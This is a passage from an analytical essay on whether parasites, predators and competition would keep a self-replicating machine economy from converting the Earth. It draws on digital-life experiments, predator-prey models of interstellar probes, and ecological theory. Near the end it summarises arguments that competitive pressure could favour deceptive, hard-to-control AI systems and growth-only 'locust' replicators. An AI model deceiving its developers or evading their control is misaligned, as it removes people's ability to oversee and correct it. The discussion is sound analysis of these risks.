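
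### Programs that borrow code

The ecologist Thomas Ray found similar parasites in Tierra, a simulated computer that he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He started with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. The memory usually held 60,000 instructions, and the system deleted older programs when it filled up. Occasional errors changed the copies. Each program had its own processor and could read and run other programs' code, but could not overwrite it.

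In Tierra, a system of self-copying computer programs, a program finds its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a short marker, which was four instructions long in the original program (Ray, 1995). A program that has lost the routine can find a neighbour's and use it to copy itself, which makes it a parasite. The typical parasite was 45 instructions long. It did its host no direct damage, because it ran the borrowed code on its own processor, but it competed for memory. When parasites became too common, many could no longer find a host nearby, and their numbers fell.

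Some hosts became immune, and some parasites found ways around the immunity. Other hosts became *hyper-parasites*. According to Ray, when a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine does not return control. It replaces the parasite's record of its own position and size with the host's, so the parasite's processor starts making copies of the host. Communities dominated by hyper-parasites evolved programs that could reproduce only in groups, and Ray reported in a later paper that cheats then invaded those groups as well.

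The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the original. It wasn't a parasite, so a complete replicator could become shorter than the typical parasite, which removes the advantage that Koonin's argument depends on.

Tierra's memory also stayed full throughout, though parasites changed the kinds of programs that filled it. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), a review of such systems, Tim Taylor adds that every run of Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new, and that programs could exploit each other only in ways Tierra's programming language already allowed.

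In Avida, a later system based on Tierra, programs reproduce faster when they solve problems that the experimenters set. The experimenters deliberately introduced the first of its best-known parasites. Luis Zaman and colleagues reported in 2014 that hosts evolving alongside such parasites developed more complex abilities than hosts evolving alone. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) likewise notes that parasites in digital models can make their hosts more complex and better at evolving. Parasites in a machine economy could similarly lead to more capable machines over time.

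### Orders that order themselves

In a factory, the recognition signal would be whatever makes the factory accept an order. Suppose it accepts any order in the right format with a valid account number. Someone designs a one-kilogram transmitter that only sends orders for more transmitters. Each takes a few minutes to build, while a daughter factory takes a year. The transmitters multiply until their orders fill the schedule and the factory stops building anything useful.

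Businesses already face milder versions of this. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, obtained over $100 million from Google and Facebook by sending invoices that seemed to come from a real supplier. The fraud barely affected either company's growth, because the money didn't create thousands of new fraudsters.

Malicious software comes closer, because it copies itself. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet to several thousand computers. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself regardless, in case the machine had given a false answer. Copies piled up until many of the machines were too slow to use. Human administrators, who were not part of the infected system, cleaned up the machines within days. A machine economy without people would need some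 equivalent of those administrators.

Morris's program was also written by a person, and ordinary software is unlikely to produce anything similar by accident. Ray pointed out that almost any random change to normal machine code stops it from working, so he gave Tierra a language that could tolerate errors. A factory that loses most of its control program will probably just stop. The parasites in RNA and Tierra are therefore better evidence about systems that can survive large copying errors than about ordinary engineering.

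Factories could also check their orders using a far smaller share of their energy than molecules can. A digital signature is a short code calculated from an entire message with a secret key, and changing even one bit of the message makes the signature invalid. Suppose the plans for a 10,000-tonne factory take up a trillion bits. Checking them might use about a thousand joules. At Drexler's 100 MJ/kg, building the factory would take 10¹⁵ joules, so skipping the check would save about a trillionth of the energy and give almost no selective advantage.

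This is a serious problem for applying Koonin's argument directly to machines, because the argument depends on full protection taking a lot of resources. But signatures don't prevent every kind of parasitism. Someone might steal the key, find a mistake in the software that checks signatures, or take the steel even when the order for it is valid.

### How much theft would stop the loop?

In the loop of steel and mining robots, a robot mines 4 tonnes a year, and a new one takes 2 tonnes and half a robot-year to assemble. If thieves take a fraction *f* of the steel, the loop has to mine 2/(1 − *f*) tonnes for each robot it builds. That takes 1/(2(1 − *f*)) robot-years. Adding the half-year of assembly and dividing 1 by the total gives the growth rate before wear:

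*g* = 2(1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*)

| Steel stolen | Yearly growth before wear | After 20% yearly wear | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 10 months |
| 5% | 97% | 77% | 11 months |
| 25% | 86% | 66% | 13 months |
| 50% | 67% | 47% | 18 months |
| 75% | 40% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 89% | 20% | 0 | Never |

The loop can tolerate a lot of steel theft because it doesn't affect assembly. If thieves take a quarter of the steel, the loop can move some robots from assembly to the mines and lose only a seventh of its growth. Stealing finished robots would do more damage, since each robot takes both mining and assembly to make. If thieves took a fraction *f* of the robots, growth before wear would be 1 − *f*, so with 20% wear the loop would stop growing once they took 80%.

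Real economies lose much less than this. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has long estimated that organisations lose about 5% of their revenue to fraud, based on its members' opinions rather than measurement. A constant 5% loss would add about ten days to each doubling of the loop. Even a permanent 50% loss would not stop it. If parasites took a fixed number of tonnes instead of a fixed share, their effect would shrink as the loop grew.

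Parasites that multiply can keep taking a larger share. Suppose the thieves are robots that steal steel and assemble copies of themselves. They still need half a robot-year for assembly, but theft is quicker than mining, so let it take an eighth of a robot-year per copy. Each thief then makes 1.6 copies a year and steals 3.2 tonnes to do so. After 20% wear, the thieves grow at 140% a year and double about every six months. The loop spends 0.8 robot-years mining the steel that each thief takes. If *R* is the number of honest robots and *T* the number of thieves, then

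*dR*/*dt* = 0.8*R* − 0.8*T*

*dT*/*dt* = 1.4*T*

If there is one thief for every thousand robots at the start, the thieves take less than 0.2% of the steel. But they double more often than the robots, and after about ten years there are as many thieves as honest robots. The thieves then take 89% of the steel, and the number of honest robots stops growing. About two months later, the thieves take all of it. The loop can no longer replace its worn-out robots, and as it declines, the thieves eventually run out of steel too. This is the collapse that Koonin's model predicts for a well-mixed population.

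It comes late, though. When the honest robots stop increasing, their number has grown about 1,400-fold, compared with about 3,200-fold if there had been no thieves. The thieves are also machines made from ore, and the total including them has grown about 2,800-fold. Over those ten years, the parasites have mostly changed which machines exist, and have reduced the total by only about a seventh.

The collapse also assumes that thieves can reach every robot and that theft stays equally easy. If steel became harder to find as honest robots grew scarce, thieves and honest robots might settle into a balance. A loop of many separate sites, each with its own mines and plants, would also have much the same protection as RNA in droplets. But isolation is hard to combine with specialisation. An economy that gets all its chips from one plant, or sends the same software to every factory, is effectively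 well mixed even if its sites are thousands of kilometres apart.

Guards are another possible defence. Suppose a tenth of the robots only hunt thieves, and they destroy enough to cut the thieves' growth from 140% to 60% a year. The guarded loop grows at 70%, so the thieves' share shrinks. Once the thieves are gone, a loop without guards would grow at 80%, and selection would favour it, as Koonin and colleagues argue. But with an advantage of only ten percentage points a year, unguarded loops that started as one in a thousand would take about 70 years to make up half the total. By then the guarded kind would have doubled about 70 times, which would require more matter than the Earth contains, so the guards should last through the period of rapid growth. They might well disappear during the thousands of years of slower work needed to convert the crust, and thieves that appeared then could still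 stop the work.

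## Machines that consume other machines

A predator breaks up other machines for material, whereas a thief takes steel from a factory but leaves the mining robots working. Predation could be an efficient way to grow, because other machines have already mined and smelted the metal. Making aluminium from scrap, for example, takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore.

But predators count towards the total too, so eating other machines might not reduce it.

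### Predators among the stars

The closest mathematical models come from the debate over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems old and large enough to contain many. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made the puzzle harder by arguing that a civilisation could launch a probe that built copies of itself at each star it reached and sent them on to further stars. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes would fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. A single civilisation anywhere in the galaxy could have done this, so people should have found a probe near the Sun by now.

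Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build the probes, because mutated ones might turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested a solution that doesn't require prudence. Some probes would mutate into predators and keep the total too low for people to notice. The argument that evolution would stop a runaway machine economy is almost identical, so the models that test it apply to both.

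### Two equations

The usual model of predators and prey dates from the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at it independently. Let *x* be the number of prey, *y* the number of predators and *t* the time. Then

*dx*/*dt* = *αx* − *βxy*

*dy*/*dt* = *δxy* − *γy*

Here *α* is the rate at which prey multiply when there are no predators, minus the rate at which they wear out. Each predator destroys *βx* prey per unit of time, so its catch doubles when the number of prey doubles. It uses that catch to build *δx* new predators in that time, and *γ* is the rate at which predators break down.

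Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) work through a case with *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.1 in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*. They don't specify the unit of time. If it is a year, the prey double in about eight months, as fast as the loop of steel and mining robots did before accounting for wear. Since *β* is five times *δ*, predators consume five prey for every new predator.

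The prey population stays constant when *α* = *βy*, which happens here at two predators. The predator population stays constant when *δx* = *γ*, which happens at two prey. Each unit of population could stand for a thousand machines or a billion. If both populations start at three, they cycle around this balance without reaching it. The predators eat the prey down to about 0.5, then run short of food and decline to about 1.2. The prey recover to nearly 5, and the predators then increase to about 3.1.

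The populations average exactly two prey and two predators over each cycle. Prey end a cycle with the same number they started with, so their growth rate *α* − *βy* must average zero, which requires an average of two predators. The same reasoning applied to the predators gives an average of two prey. Without predators, the three original prey would have grown to about 66,000 after ten years.

A real environment can support only a limited number of prey, even if nothing eats them. Ecologists include this limit, called the carrying capacity *K*, by replacing *αx* with *αx*(1 − *x*/*K*). With a *K* of 100, the cycles die away and the prey settle at two, or 2% of capacity. The predators settle at 1.96, so all the machines together come to about 4% of capacity.

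The number of prey at this balance depends only on *γ* and *δ*. Raising the capacity to 1,000 would still leave two prey, and doubling the rate at which prey copy themselves would about double the number of predators without increasing the number of prey. This result is very favorable to the hope that predators will limit a machine economy.

Predators might wipe out all the machines, including themselves. If the original equations start with 300 prey and 300 predators, the prey fall to about 10⁻³⁷⁵ of a machine before they recover. Modellers call this the attofox problem, after a model of rabies in which the fox population recovered from about a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre. In reality the prey would be extinct, and the predators would then run out of food and break down. But this would happen only if the predators could find all the prey.

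### Half a million survivors

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) tested Chyba and Hand's idea by running these equations on a simulated network of 500 stars. Each star had its own prey and predators, some of which travelled to neighbouring stars at a fixed speed. In the main runs, each star could support up to 20,000 prey.

At Forgan's rates, the populations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, which leaves the prey at 5% of capacity. The whole network soon approached this balance when probes moved freely between stars, but took 200 to 400 million years when very few moved. When Forgan let the growth rate, capacity and migration rate differ from star to star, the populations oscillated in more complicated ways, but many prey always survived.

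Predation fails to explain the Fermi paradox, because 5% of capacity across 500 stars is still half a million prey probes, and the predators are probes as well. Forgan calls the explanation "weak at best". The population would have to be close to zero to explain why people have seen no probes, but a limit of 5% could still greatly benefit the Earth. If machines would otherwise use all the sunlight, Forgan's predators would leave most of it for plants.

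### Predators that can also mine

Forgan's predators live entirely on other probes, as foxes live on rabbits. Chen and colleagues think this is unrealistic. A fox can't digest grass, but a predatory probe is descended from probes that mined asteroids. An error that stopped it recognising its relatives would be unlikely to disable its mining equipment as well. They therefore add two terms to the equations:

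*dx*/*dt* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

*dy*/*dt* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Chen and colleagues set the rate at which predators build copies of themselves from raw materials (*A*) to 0.95 and the rate at which prey mutate into predators (*B*) to 0.01. They leave the other rates unchanged and start with 300 predators and 300 prey. The prey soon die out. The predator population keeps growing exponentially, or levels off if the environment has a limited capacity.

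The prey can increase only while there are fewer than about two predators. In the original model, the predators ran short of food and declined, which let the prey recover. Predators that can mine keep multiplying, so the prey never recover. Setting *B* to zero doesn't change the outcome, because a single mutation at the start is enough to produce it.

With the prey gone, the predator population grows at *A* − *γ*, or 75% a year, and doubles every 11 months, compared with every eight months for the original machines. Chen and colleagues conclude that predators would reduce the total number of probes even less than Forgan thought, and that new predators would presumably replace the old ones repeatedly.

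The result depends on how well the predators can mine, as the same equations show when *A* varies and *B* is zero.

| Predators' copying rate from raw materials, *A* | Prey in the end | Predators in the end | Total number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predators | Grow without limit | None | Doubles every 8 months |
| 0 | 2 on average | 2 on average | About 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 on average | 2 on average | About 2.5 |
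| 0.25 | None | Grow without limit | Doubles every 14 years |
| 0.95 | None | Grow without limit | Doubles every 11 months |

Predators stop the total from growing only if they depend on prey, which in these equations means that *A* is less than *γ*. They can still mine a little, as long as mining alone can't replace the predators that break down. This even helps keep the total low, because predators with a second source of material can survive on fewer prey. But if they can replace themselves entirely from raw materials, they don't need prey, and nothing in the equations stops them from multiplying.

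But predators that mine badly could still greatly slow total growth. At an *A* of 0.25, they would destroy all the fast-growing miners and then take about 440 years to complete 32 doublings, compared with 22 years for the miners without predators. This delay might not last, since any predator that mined a little better than the others would leave more copies.

Predators that break down easily don't limit the total very tightly either. Chen and colleagues try giving the predators a breakdown rate of 5,000 and no ability to mine. The prey still stop growing, but at about 48,000 rather than two.

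Chen and colleagues also advise anyone designing probes to explore the galaxy to keep a probe's ability to gather material separate from its ability to recognise other probes. If a probe were designed to stop gathering material once it had mutated too far to recognise the others, a single error would be more likely to affect both functions. Such an error would leave a predator that could eat only the original probes, and that predator could stop the whole population from growing. Someone who built predators on purpose to stop a machine economy would instead want ones that couldn't mine.

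Such dependence is plausible for industrial machines. Many steelworks today melt scrap in electric furnaces and have no equipment to smelt ore. A predator that could only melt scrap would take less time and material to copy than one that could also mine and smelt ore. While prey were common, selection might remove the mining and smelting equipment, just as Spiegelman's viral RNA lost the genes it didn't need. The resulting specialists could then eat the predators that still mined, along with any surviving prey. If every machine that could mine was also food for something that couldn't, the total machine population might stay low.

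### When predators and prey share food

Many animals eat their competitors. In deserts, for example, spiders and scorpions compete for insects and also eat each other. Ecologists call this intraguild predation. *A Theoretical Framework for Intraguild Predation* (Holt and Polis, 1997) describes when such a predator can coexist with its prey. The main condition is that the prey must be better at competing for the shared food.

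"Better" here means having a lower *R\**, the amount of food left when a population has eaten so much that it can only just replace its losses. If two species compete for one food and neither eats the other, the one with the lower *R\** wins because it can live on an amount too small for its rival.

For example, harvesting machines might burn plants for fuel and be able to replace themselves as long as each square metre of land carries at least 1 kg of plants. Their predators might harvest plants too, but less efficiently, and need 4 kg. Harvesters alone would reduce the plants to 1 kg, and predators alone would leave 4 kg. If the two coexist, the plants settle between these levels. There must be more than 1 kg for the harvesters to replace those lost to predators, and less than 4 kg because otherwise the predators would keep multiplying even without prey.

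If the predators needed only half a kilogram, they would outcompete the harvesters for plants even without eating any of them, drive them out, and leave fewer plants than before. Predators that share their prey's food therefore protect that food only if they are worse than their prey at gathering it. This agrees with the table above, where the total grew more slowly when the predators were poor miners.

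*Alternative Prey and the Dynamics of Intraguild Predation* (Holt and Huxel, 2007) reviews earlier models of predators and prey that eat the same food. Those models predicted that the prey would dominate where this food was produced slowly, the predators would dominate where it was produced quickly, and both would survive in between. A planet whose sunlight and ore were mostly unused would be a rich environment, so predators in a young machine economy might have a good chance of replacing their prey entirely.

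This is more likely if the predators have other sources of food. Holt and Huxel find that a predator with enough food of its own can persist while it drives its prey extinct, even if it gains nothing from attacking them. Robots that broke up mining machines could probably also break up cars, ships and bridges, and live on those while they destroyed the last mining machines. Mining machines with a resource of their own, such as ore in places that predators couldn't reach, would be much harder to eliminate.

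Holt and Huxel also point out that many natural communities of this kind persist even though simple models of them are often unstable. They think one reason is that the models leave out other prey. The models' predictions of extinction are therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen among machines.

The theory also assumes that food is replenished, as plants and sunlight are, which isn't true of ore. Even a small, stable population of machines uses some ore every year to replace its losses, so it eventually exhausts the supply unless it recycles nearly everything. By keeping harvesters scarce, predators might preserve a forest indefinitely, but they could only make a deposit of iron last longer.

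### Catching the front

Wiley objects to Chyba and Hand that predators would start too far behind the original probes to catch them all. The probes spread outwards from their home star as fast as they can travel. A predator that first appears some way behind them has to cover the same distance and stop just as often to copy itself, so it can't catch up. Predators that stopped less often might overtake the probes in one direction, but not in every direction at once.

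Wiley compares the probes to a bacterial culture spreading across a dish. The prey form an expanding disc, and the predators form a smaller disc that starts later inside it. In an infinite space, the smaller disc never catches up. He accepts that a galaxy has edges, and that perfectly deadly predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey. But if the predators appeared to the east of the home star, the prey's western front would reach the edge of the galaxy before they caught it.

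Predators could still keep the prey out of some areas. To the east, they might eat every probe that tried to pass, leaving a "predator shadow" beyond them that the original probes never reached. If predators arose in enough places around the home star, they could enclose the prey completely. The shadow would stay empty only if the predators needed prey to live on, because predators that could mine would spread through it themselves.

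Machines on Earth would have much less room to spread. No place is more than about 20,000 km from any other, and a cargo ship travelling at 40 km/h covers that distance in three weeks. Factories that take eight months to double couldn't stay ahead of predators for long just by spreading. Machines would also do most of the work of converting the crust after they had reached every continent, during thousands of years of digging in places that predators could reach.

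Wiley's argument applies better to grey goo. Freitas estimates that the goo would take about a month to cover the globe, and predators drifting on the same wind would stay behind the front for most of that time. If the goo ate the plants as it arrived, the predators would mostly find it on land that was already bare, and they could eventually destroy all of it without saving much of the forest.

### What the equations leave out

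Both Forgan and Chen's group assume perfect mixing, and in their models a predator's catch rises in proportion to the number of prey, however common they become. With 100 prey and the rates above, one predator would take apart 50 machines and build ten new predators a year.

Real predators need time to take machines apart. If each could dismantle no more than five prey a year, it could build only one copy a year, and after breakdowns the predators would grow by at most 80% a year, while the prey grow by 100%. Where prey are plentiful and outnumber the predators by more than 25 to one, they would keep growing faster than the predators until they ran short of space or materials. Predators would have to copy themselves faster than their prey to stop an economy while it was still growing, which they might manage because they don't need to mine.

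The rates also stay fixed, so the prey never develop ways to hide or fight back. With a capacity of 100, a defence that used few resources and cut the predators' catch rate to a tenth would raise the balance from 2 prey and 1.96 predators to 20 prey and 16 predators, or from about 4% of capacity to 36%. If the defence cut the catch rate more than fiftyfold, the predators would die out.

Forgan's model gives each star an unlimited supply of material, though he suggests that a capacity that shrinks over time would be more realistic. He expects the debris around a typical star to last too long for the shrinkage to matter to the Fermi paradox. Depletion matters a great deal for the Earth, because the concern is that machines will use up the material.

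The equations also count only the machines that exist at any one time, and a small population can still use a lot of material. At the balance of 2 prey and 1.96 predators, the prey build almost two new machines a year to replace the ones that predators break up. If all the machines have the same mass, only a fifth of the broken-up material goes into new predators. If nothing reused the rest, the prey would have to mine enough ore for 98 machines every 50 years, nearly enough to build the 100 machines the environment could support.

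### Robots made from other robots' parts

Robots can already take in parts from other robots in a limited way. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025, Science Advances) reports experiments with bar-shaped robots called Truss Links. Each link has a battery and a magnet at either end, stretches from 28 cm to 43 cm, and on its own can only crawl forwards and backwards.

Three of six separate links formed a triangle, the other three formed a star, and the two shapes joined. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. It then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. In another test, the robot dropped a link that was simulating a dead battery and replaced it with one it found nearby.

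The experiments came closest to reproduction when one finished robot helped to make another. It reached down through a slot in a platform and lifted a flat arrangement of six links until they could close into a second tetrahedron. There were 61 trials in all, and even after the last change to the setup, the process worked only three times in ten.

Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* presents the work as a step towards self-sustaining robot ecologies. That may be true, but the experiments were far from predation, because a person controlled the links from a keyboard and no robot had to overcome another's resistance. Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs with random movements. None produced a tetrahedron in the 20 minutes allowed, though they expect that longer or more numerous runs would. People built all the links that the robots rearranged, at more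 than $200 each in materials, and charged their batteries.

Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as taking in material only as robots or robot parts, with energy supplied separately. A predator that could grow only this way couldn't use ore, so it would be the dependent kind that can limit the total. It would also need prey whose parts fitted its own. The links could join easily because they all had the same magnetic connectors. A machine economy with several incompatible sets of parts would be much harder to eat, but it would also have more trouble repairing one machine with pieces of another. Predators could melt down incompatible parts, but that would require furnaces and a lot more energy.

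## What competition between replicators selects for

Two lines of mining machines that need the same ore can hold each other back even if neither steals from the other or takes it apart. On one view, competitors waste resources on getting ahead of each other, so several machine economies would convert the Earth more slowly than one working alone. On the opposite view, competition weeds out machines that are slow or leave usable matter in the ground, so the survivors would be the quickest and most thorough converters.

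### Living on less

The *R\** rule, which the ecologist David Tilman worked out around 1980, supports the second view. It predicts that the winner will be whichever competitor can live on the least of a shared resource, and a short equation gives that amount. Let *R* be the amount of a resource that is still available, and suppose a population loses a fixed share *m* of its members each year. Its growth before losses rises with *R* and levels off at a maximum *μ*, so its net yearly growth is

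*μR*/(*k* + *R*) − *m*

where *k* is the amount of resource at which growth before losses reaches half its maximum. The population holds steady when *R* = *mk*/(*μ* − *m*), and this amount is its *R\**.

Suppose two lines of machines extract metal from soil, and each loses 20% of its machines a year to wear. Before subtracting those losses, the fast line can grow by up to 220% a year and the thrifty line by up to 60%. The fast line needs 10 kg of metal per tonne of soil to reach half its maximum rate, while the thrifty line needs only 1 kg.

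| Metal left in each tonne of soil | Fast line's yearly growth | Thrifty line's yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 180% | 39% |
| 10 kg | 90% | 35% |
| 1 kg | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 kg | −10% | 0 |

While metal is plentiful, the fast line grows much faster than the thrifty line. Below about 2.4 kg of metal per tonne, the thrifty line grows faster, and it keeps extracting metal after the fast line has stopped growing. Competition from the thrifty line reduces the metal left over to 0.5 kg per tonne, half of what the fast line would leave on its own.

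Because nothing replenishes ore, machines that had drawn it down to their *R\** would keep mining as they wore out, leaving less than *R\**.

Tilman and two colleagues tested the rule in 1981 with diatoms, algae that build their shells from silica. One species, *Synedra*, could reduce the silica to a lower level than another, *Asterionella*, and it displaced *Asterionella* when the two grew together. Most later tests have also used plankton in laboratories, where few other factors interfere.

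The same reasoning works in reverse for heat. If heat stops growth, the lineage that can copy itself at the highest temperature wins. Machines that stopped at 373 K would lose to machines that kept going at 400 K, where Freitas's formula lets the planet shed nearly 50% more waste heat. The heat limit depends on a chosen surface temperature, but no one would set that temperature if the machines were competing.

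### What contests use up

The *R\** rule does not account for fighting. A line that needed rich ore might still win by destroying rivals that could use poorer ore, and it would then leave more metal in the ground than they would have.

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two rivals spend *x* and *y* to win a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. The first rival's expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. This is largest when one more unit of spending adds one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Because the rivals are alike, each spends *V*/4, and together they spend half the value of the prize. With *n* rivals, the total is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, so ten rivals would spend 90% of it.

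Tree trunks are largely the product of a contest like this. If every tree in a forest stayed knee-high, their leaves would catch about the same total light with far less wood, but any tree that grew taller would shade the others. According to figures Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens compiled in the 1970s, temperate broadleaf forest produces about twice as much new plant matter per unit area each year as temperate grassland, and holds nearly twenty times as much plant matter in total. Drought and fire explain some of the difference, but the contest has clearly not reduced the amount of living matter, because trunks are themselves made of living or once-living matter.

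Weapons would count towards the total in the same way. If an ore deposit can supply 1,000 tonnes of machines and the rivals put half of it into weapons, the deposit is still gone. What the weapons do is slow down growth, since they don't mine. In the loop of steel and mining robots, let *a* be the share of robots that only fight and *w* the share that wear and battle destroy each year. The loop then grows at a yearly rate of

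*g* = 1 − *a* − *w*

With 20% wear and no fighting, that is 80%. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending at about 2.5% of world output in 2024. Diverting the same share of robots to fighting would add about ten days to each doubling. The United States spent roughly 40% of its output on World War II in 1944, and diverting that share would increase the loop's doubling time from ten months to 21.

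Growth stops when *a* and *w* add up to 1, for instance if 40% of the robots fight and 60% of all robots are lost every year. Such a war could hold down the total number of robots until one side won or they made peace. I can see few other ways for competitors alone to limit the total, and the war would need to be much worse than the Second World War.

### Viruses that hold back

Selection sometimes favours replicators that exploit their food less aggressively. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2006. They grew *E. coli* in an array of 192 small wells and infected it with T4, a virus that kills the cells it multiplies in. Once the virus has wiped out the bacteria in its well, it can keep multiplying only if it reaches another well. A robot regularly moved small amounts of liquid between wells, in some runs only from neighbouring wells and in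 others from any well in the array.

When the viruses could travel anywhere, rapacious strains evolved. They beat more prudent strains in any well that contained both. When migration was local, the prudent strains dominated, because a rapacious strain soon used up the bacteria around it and could not reach more.

A machine economy with cargo ships looks much more like the first case than the second. In wells without rapacious rivals, the prudent viruses produced more viruses than the rapacious strains did, so restraint raised the total number of viruses.

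Something similar happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill rabbits. The first strain killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains were less lethal, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus, but they still killed 70–95%.

In both cases the food grows back. A lineage of machines that held its own patch of forest could gain by harvesting it slowly, and selection might favour slow harvesters if no rival could reach the patch. Ore left in the ground doesn't multiply, so a machine gains nothing by waiting and risks losing the ore to another machine. Evolved restraint might therefore save some plants, but it gives little reason to expect the crust to survive.

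### Selection that ends in extinction

Competition can also select for traits that drive the whole population to extinction. Theoretical biologists call this *evolutionary suicide*, and it often happens because the favoured individuals ruin something the whole population needs.

Suppose plants can't regrow once less than 0.5 kg is left on each square metre, and harvesting machines need 1 kg per square metre to replace their losses. By Tilman's rule, a variant that needs only 0.8 kg displaces them, and one that needs 0.6 kg then displaces that variant. Each replacement leaves the plants a little scarcer. A variant that needs 0.4 kg also wins, but it cuts the plants below the level at which they can regrow, so they die out and then the machines do too. A harvester that left the plants alone would not have prevented this, because a variant that needed less would have harvested them.

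Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed a collapse of this kind in 2003 in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When these bacteria starve, they gather into mounds and some of them turn into tough spores. Certain "cheater" strains produce more than their share of spores when mixed with other strains, but very few on their own. Over repeated rounds of starvation, some cheaters became so common that the population crashed, in some cases to extinction.

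The effect on the Earth depends on what the machines ruin. If they ruin the forest, their extinction comes too late to save it. But they might also ruin equipment they all share. If every factory relies on one chip plant, and factories that contribute nothing to its upkeep grow slightly faster, those factories could spread until the plant closes. The economy would then run down with almost all of the crust untouched. Separate groups with their own chip plants would be safer, much as RNA was in separate droplets.

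### Colonists in a hurry

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asks what competition would select for among settlers who spread from star to star. In his model, each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards new stars. A star belongs to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one.

Let *x* be the distance from a colony to its daughter colony, and *T* the time between their foundings. A line of colonies advances at a speed of *x*/*T*, and can keep doing so only if each colony founds at least one more on average. If colonies at the front could found more than one, some could launch seeds earlier, found fewer daughters and pull ahead. So selection at the front favours the behaviour with the largest *x*/*T* that still yields an average of exactly one surviving daughter. If one seed in ten survives the journey, and a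 colony can launch ten seeds after one year or a thousand after five, the front will consist of colonies that launch after one year.

These colonists are poor converters because they take what they can use quickly and abandon the rest, and any stragglers hurry to catch up. Hanson's model predicts large quiet regions with "vast unused resources" behind the front. In a mailing list exchange from March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure would act only at the borders between rival regions and might leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

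So a race for territory and a contest over scarce resources select for nearly opposite traits, and the result for the Earth depends on which kind of competition lasts. In Hanson's later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), colonists expand into open space, hindered only by nature and each other. On Earth, ships could reach every coast within weeks. Once machines had claimed all the land, a line could find unclaimed territory only by leaving the planet, and Tilman's rule would apply to those that stayed.

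### Values that get in the way

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that evolution may not keep favouring what people value. Minds that spent time on play, art or conversation for its own sake could lose out to minds that spent all their time working and copying themselves. In one of his scenarios, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their functions to efficient specialised modules, until a very complex and productive economy contains nobody who is conscious.

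Binder's growth rates give some idea of how strong this pressure could be. At current operating hours, his automated economy doubles in 3 years if it supplies people and in 1.5 years if it doesn't. An economy that didn't supply people would catch up with one that did in about 20 years, even if it started with only 1% of their combined size.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument about the near future in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, he argues, because they vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more than others. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to adopt the systems that help them win, even if those systems are deceptive or hard to control. He doesn't consider this inevitable, and proposes designing the systems' motivations carefully,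 restricting what they may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

For now, people choose which systems to copy, and selection by people has made cattle tamer over the centuries. Hendrycks's argument is about what people will choose when a competitor is gaining on them. It has little bearing on whether the whole Earth would be converted, because a company trying to beat its rivals still has customers and wants a planet where it can sell to them.

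Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, rivals waste resources on a race or an arms build-up that they would all prefer to avoid, and they could in principle solve this by coordinating. In the second, some competitors, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", care only about growth. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would never do that and would gladly sign a treaty against it, but a locust would have no reason to sign.

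A common answer to worries like Bostrom's is that people with other goals can copy the locusts' strategy, grow just as fast, and later use the resources they gain for what they care about. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Paul Christiano. He says it could fail because people may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and may have to protect fragile human bodies.

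On Earth, the fragile bodies alone would be a large handicap. A rival that could tolerate a surface temperature of 373 K could release about 37 times as much waste heat as people who wanted to limit warming to 4°C. Because both sides share a planet, the rival's heat would warm the careful side too, which would therefore have to stop the rival while it was still small. Carlsmith says much the same about locusts in general and finds it frightening, since preventing every locust from growing requires a great deal of control over everyone else.

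### Property, trade and treaties

Hanson's race depends on nobody owning the empty stars. In the mailing list exchange, Hanson noted that property rights could only slow colonisation, since it already goes as fast as it can without them. But he saw a problem with "sooners", people who slip ahead of the permitted front. The resources needed to catch a sooner rise roughly exponentially with the sooner's lead.

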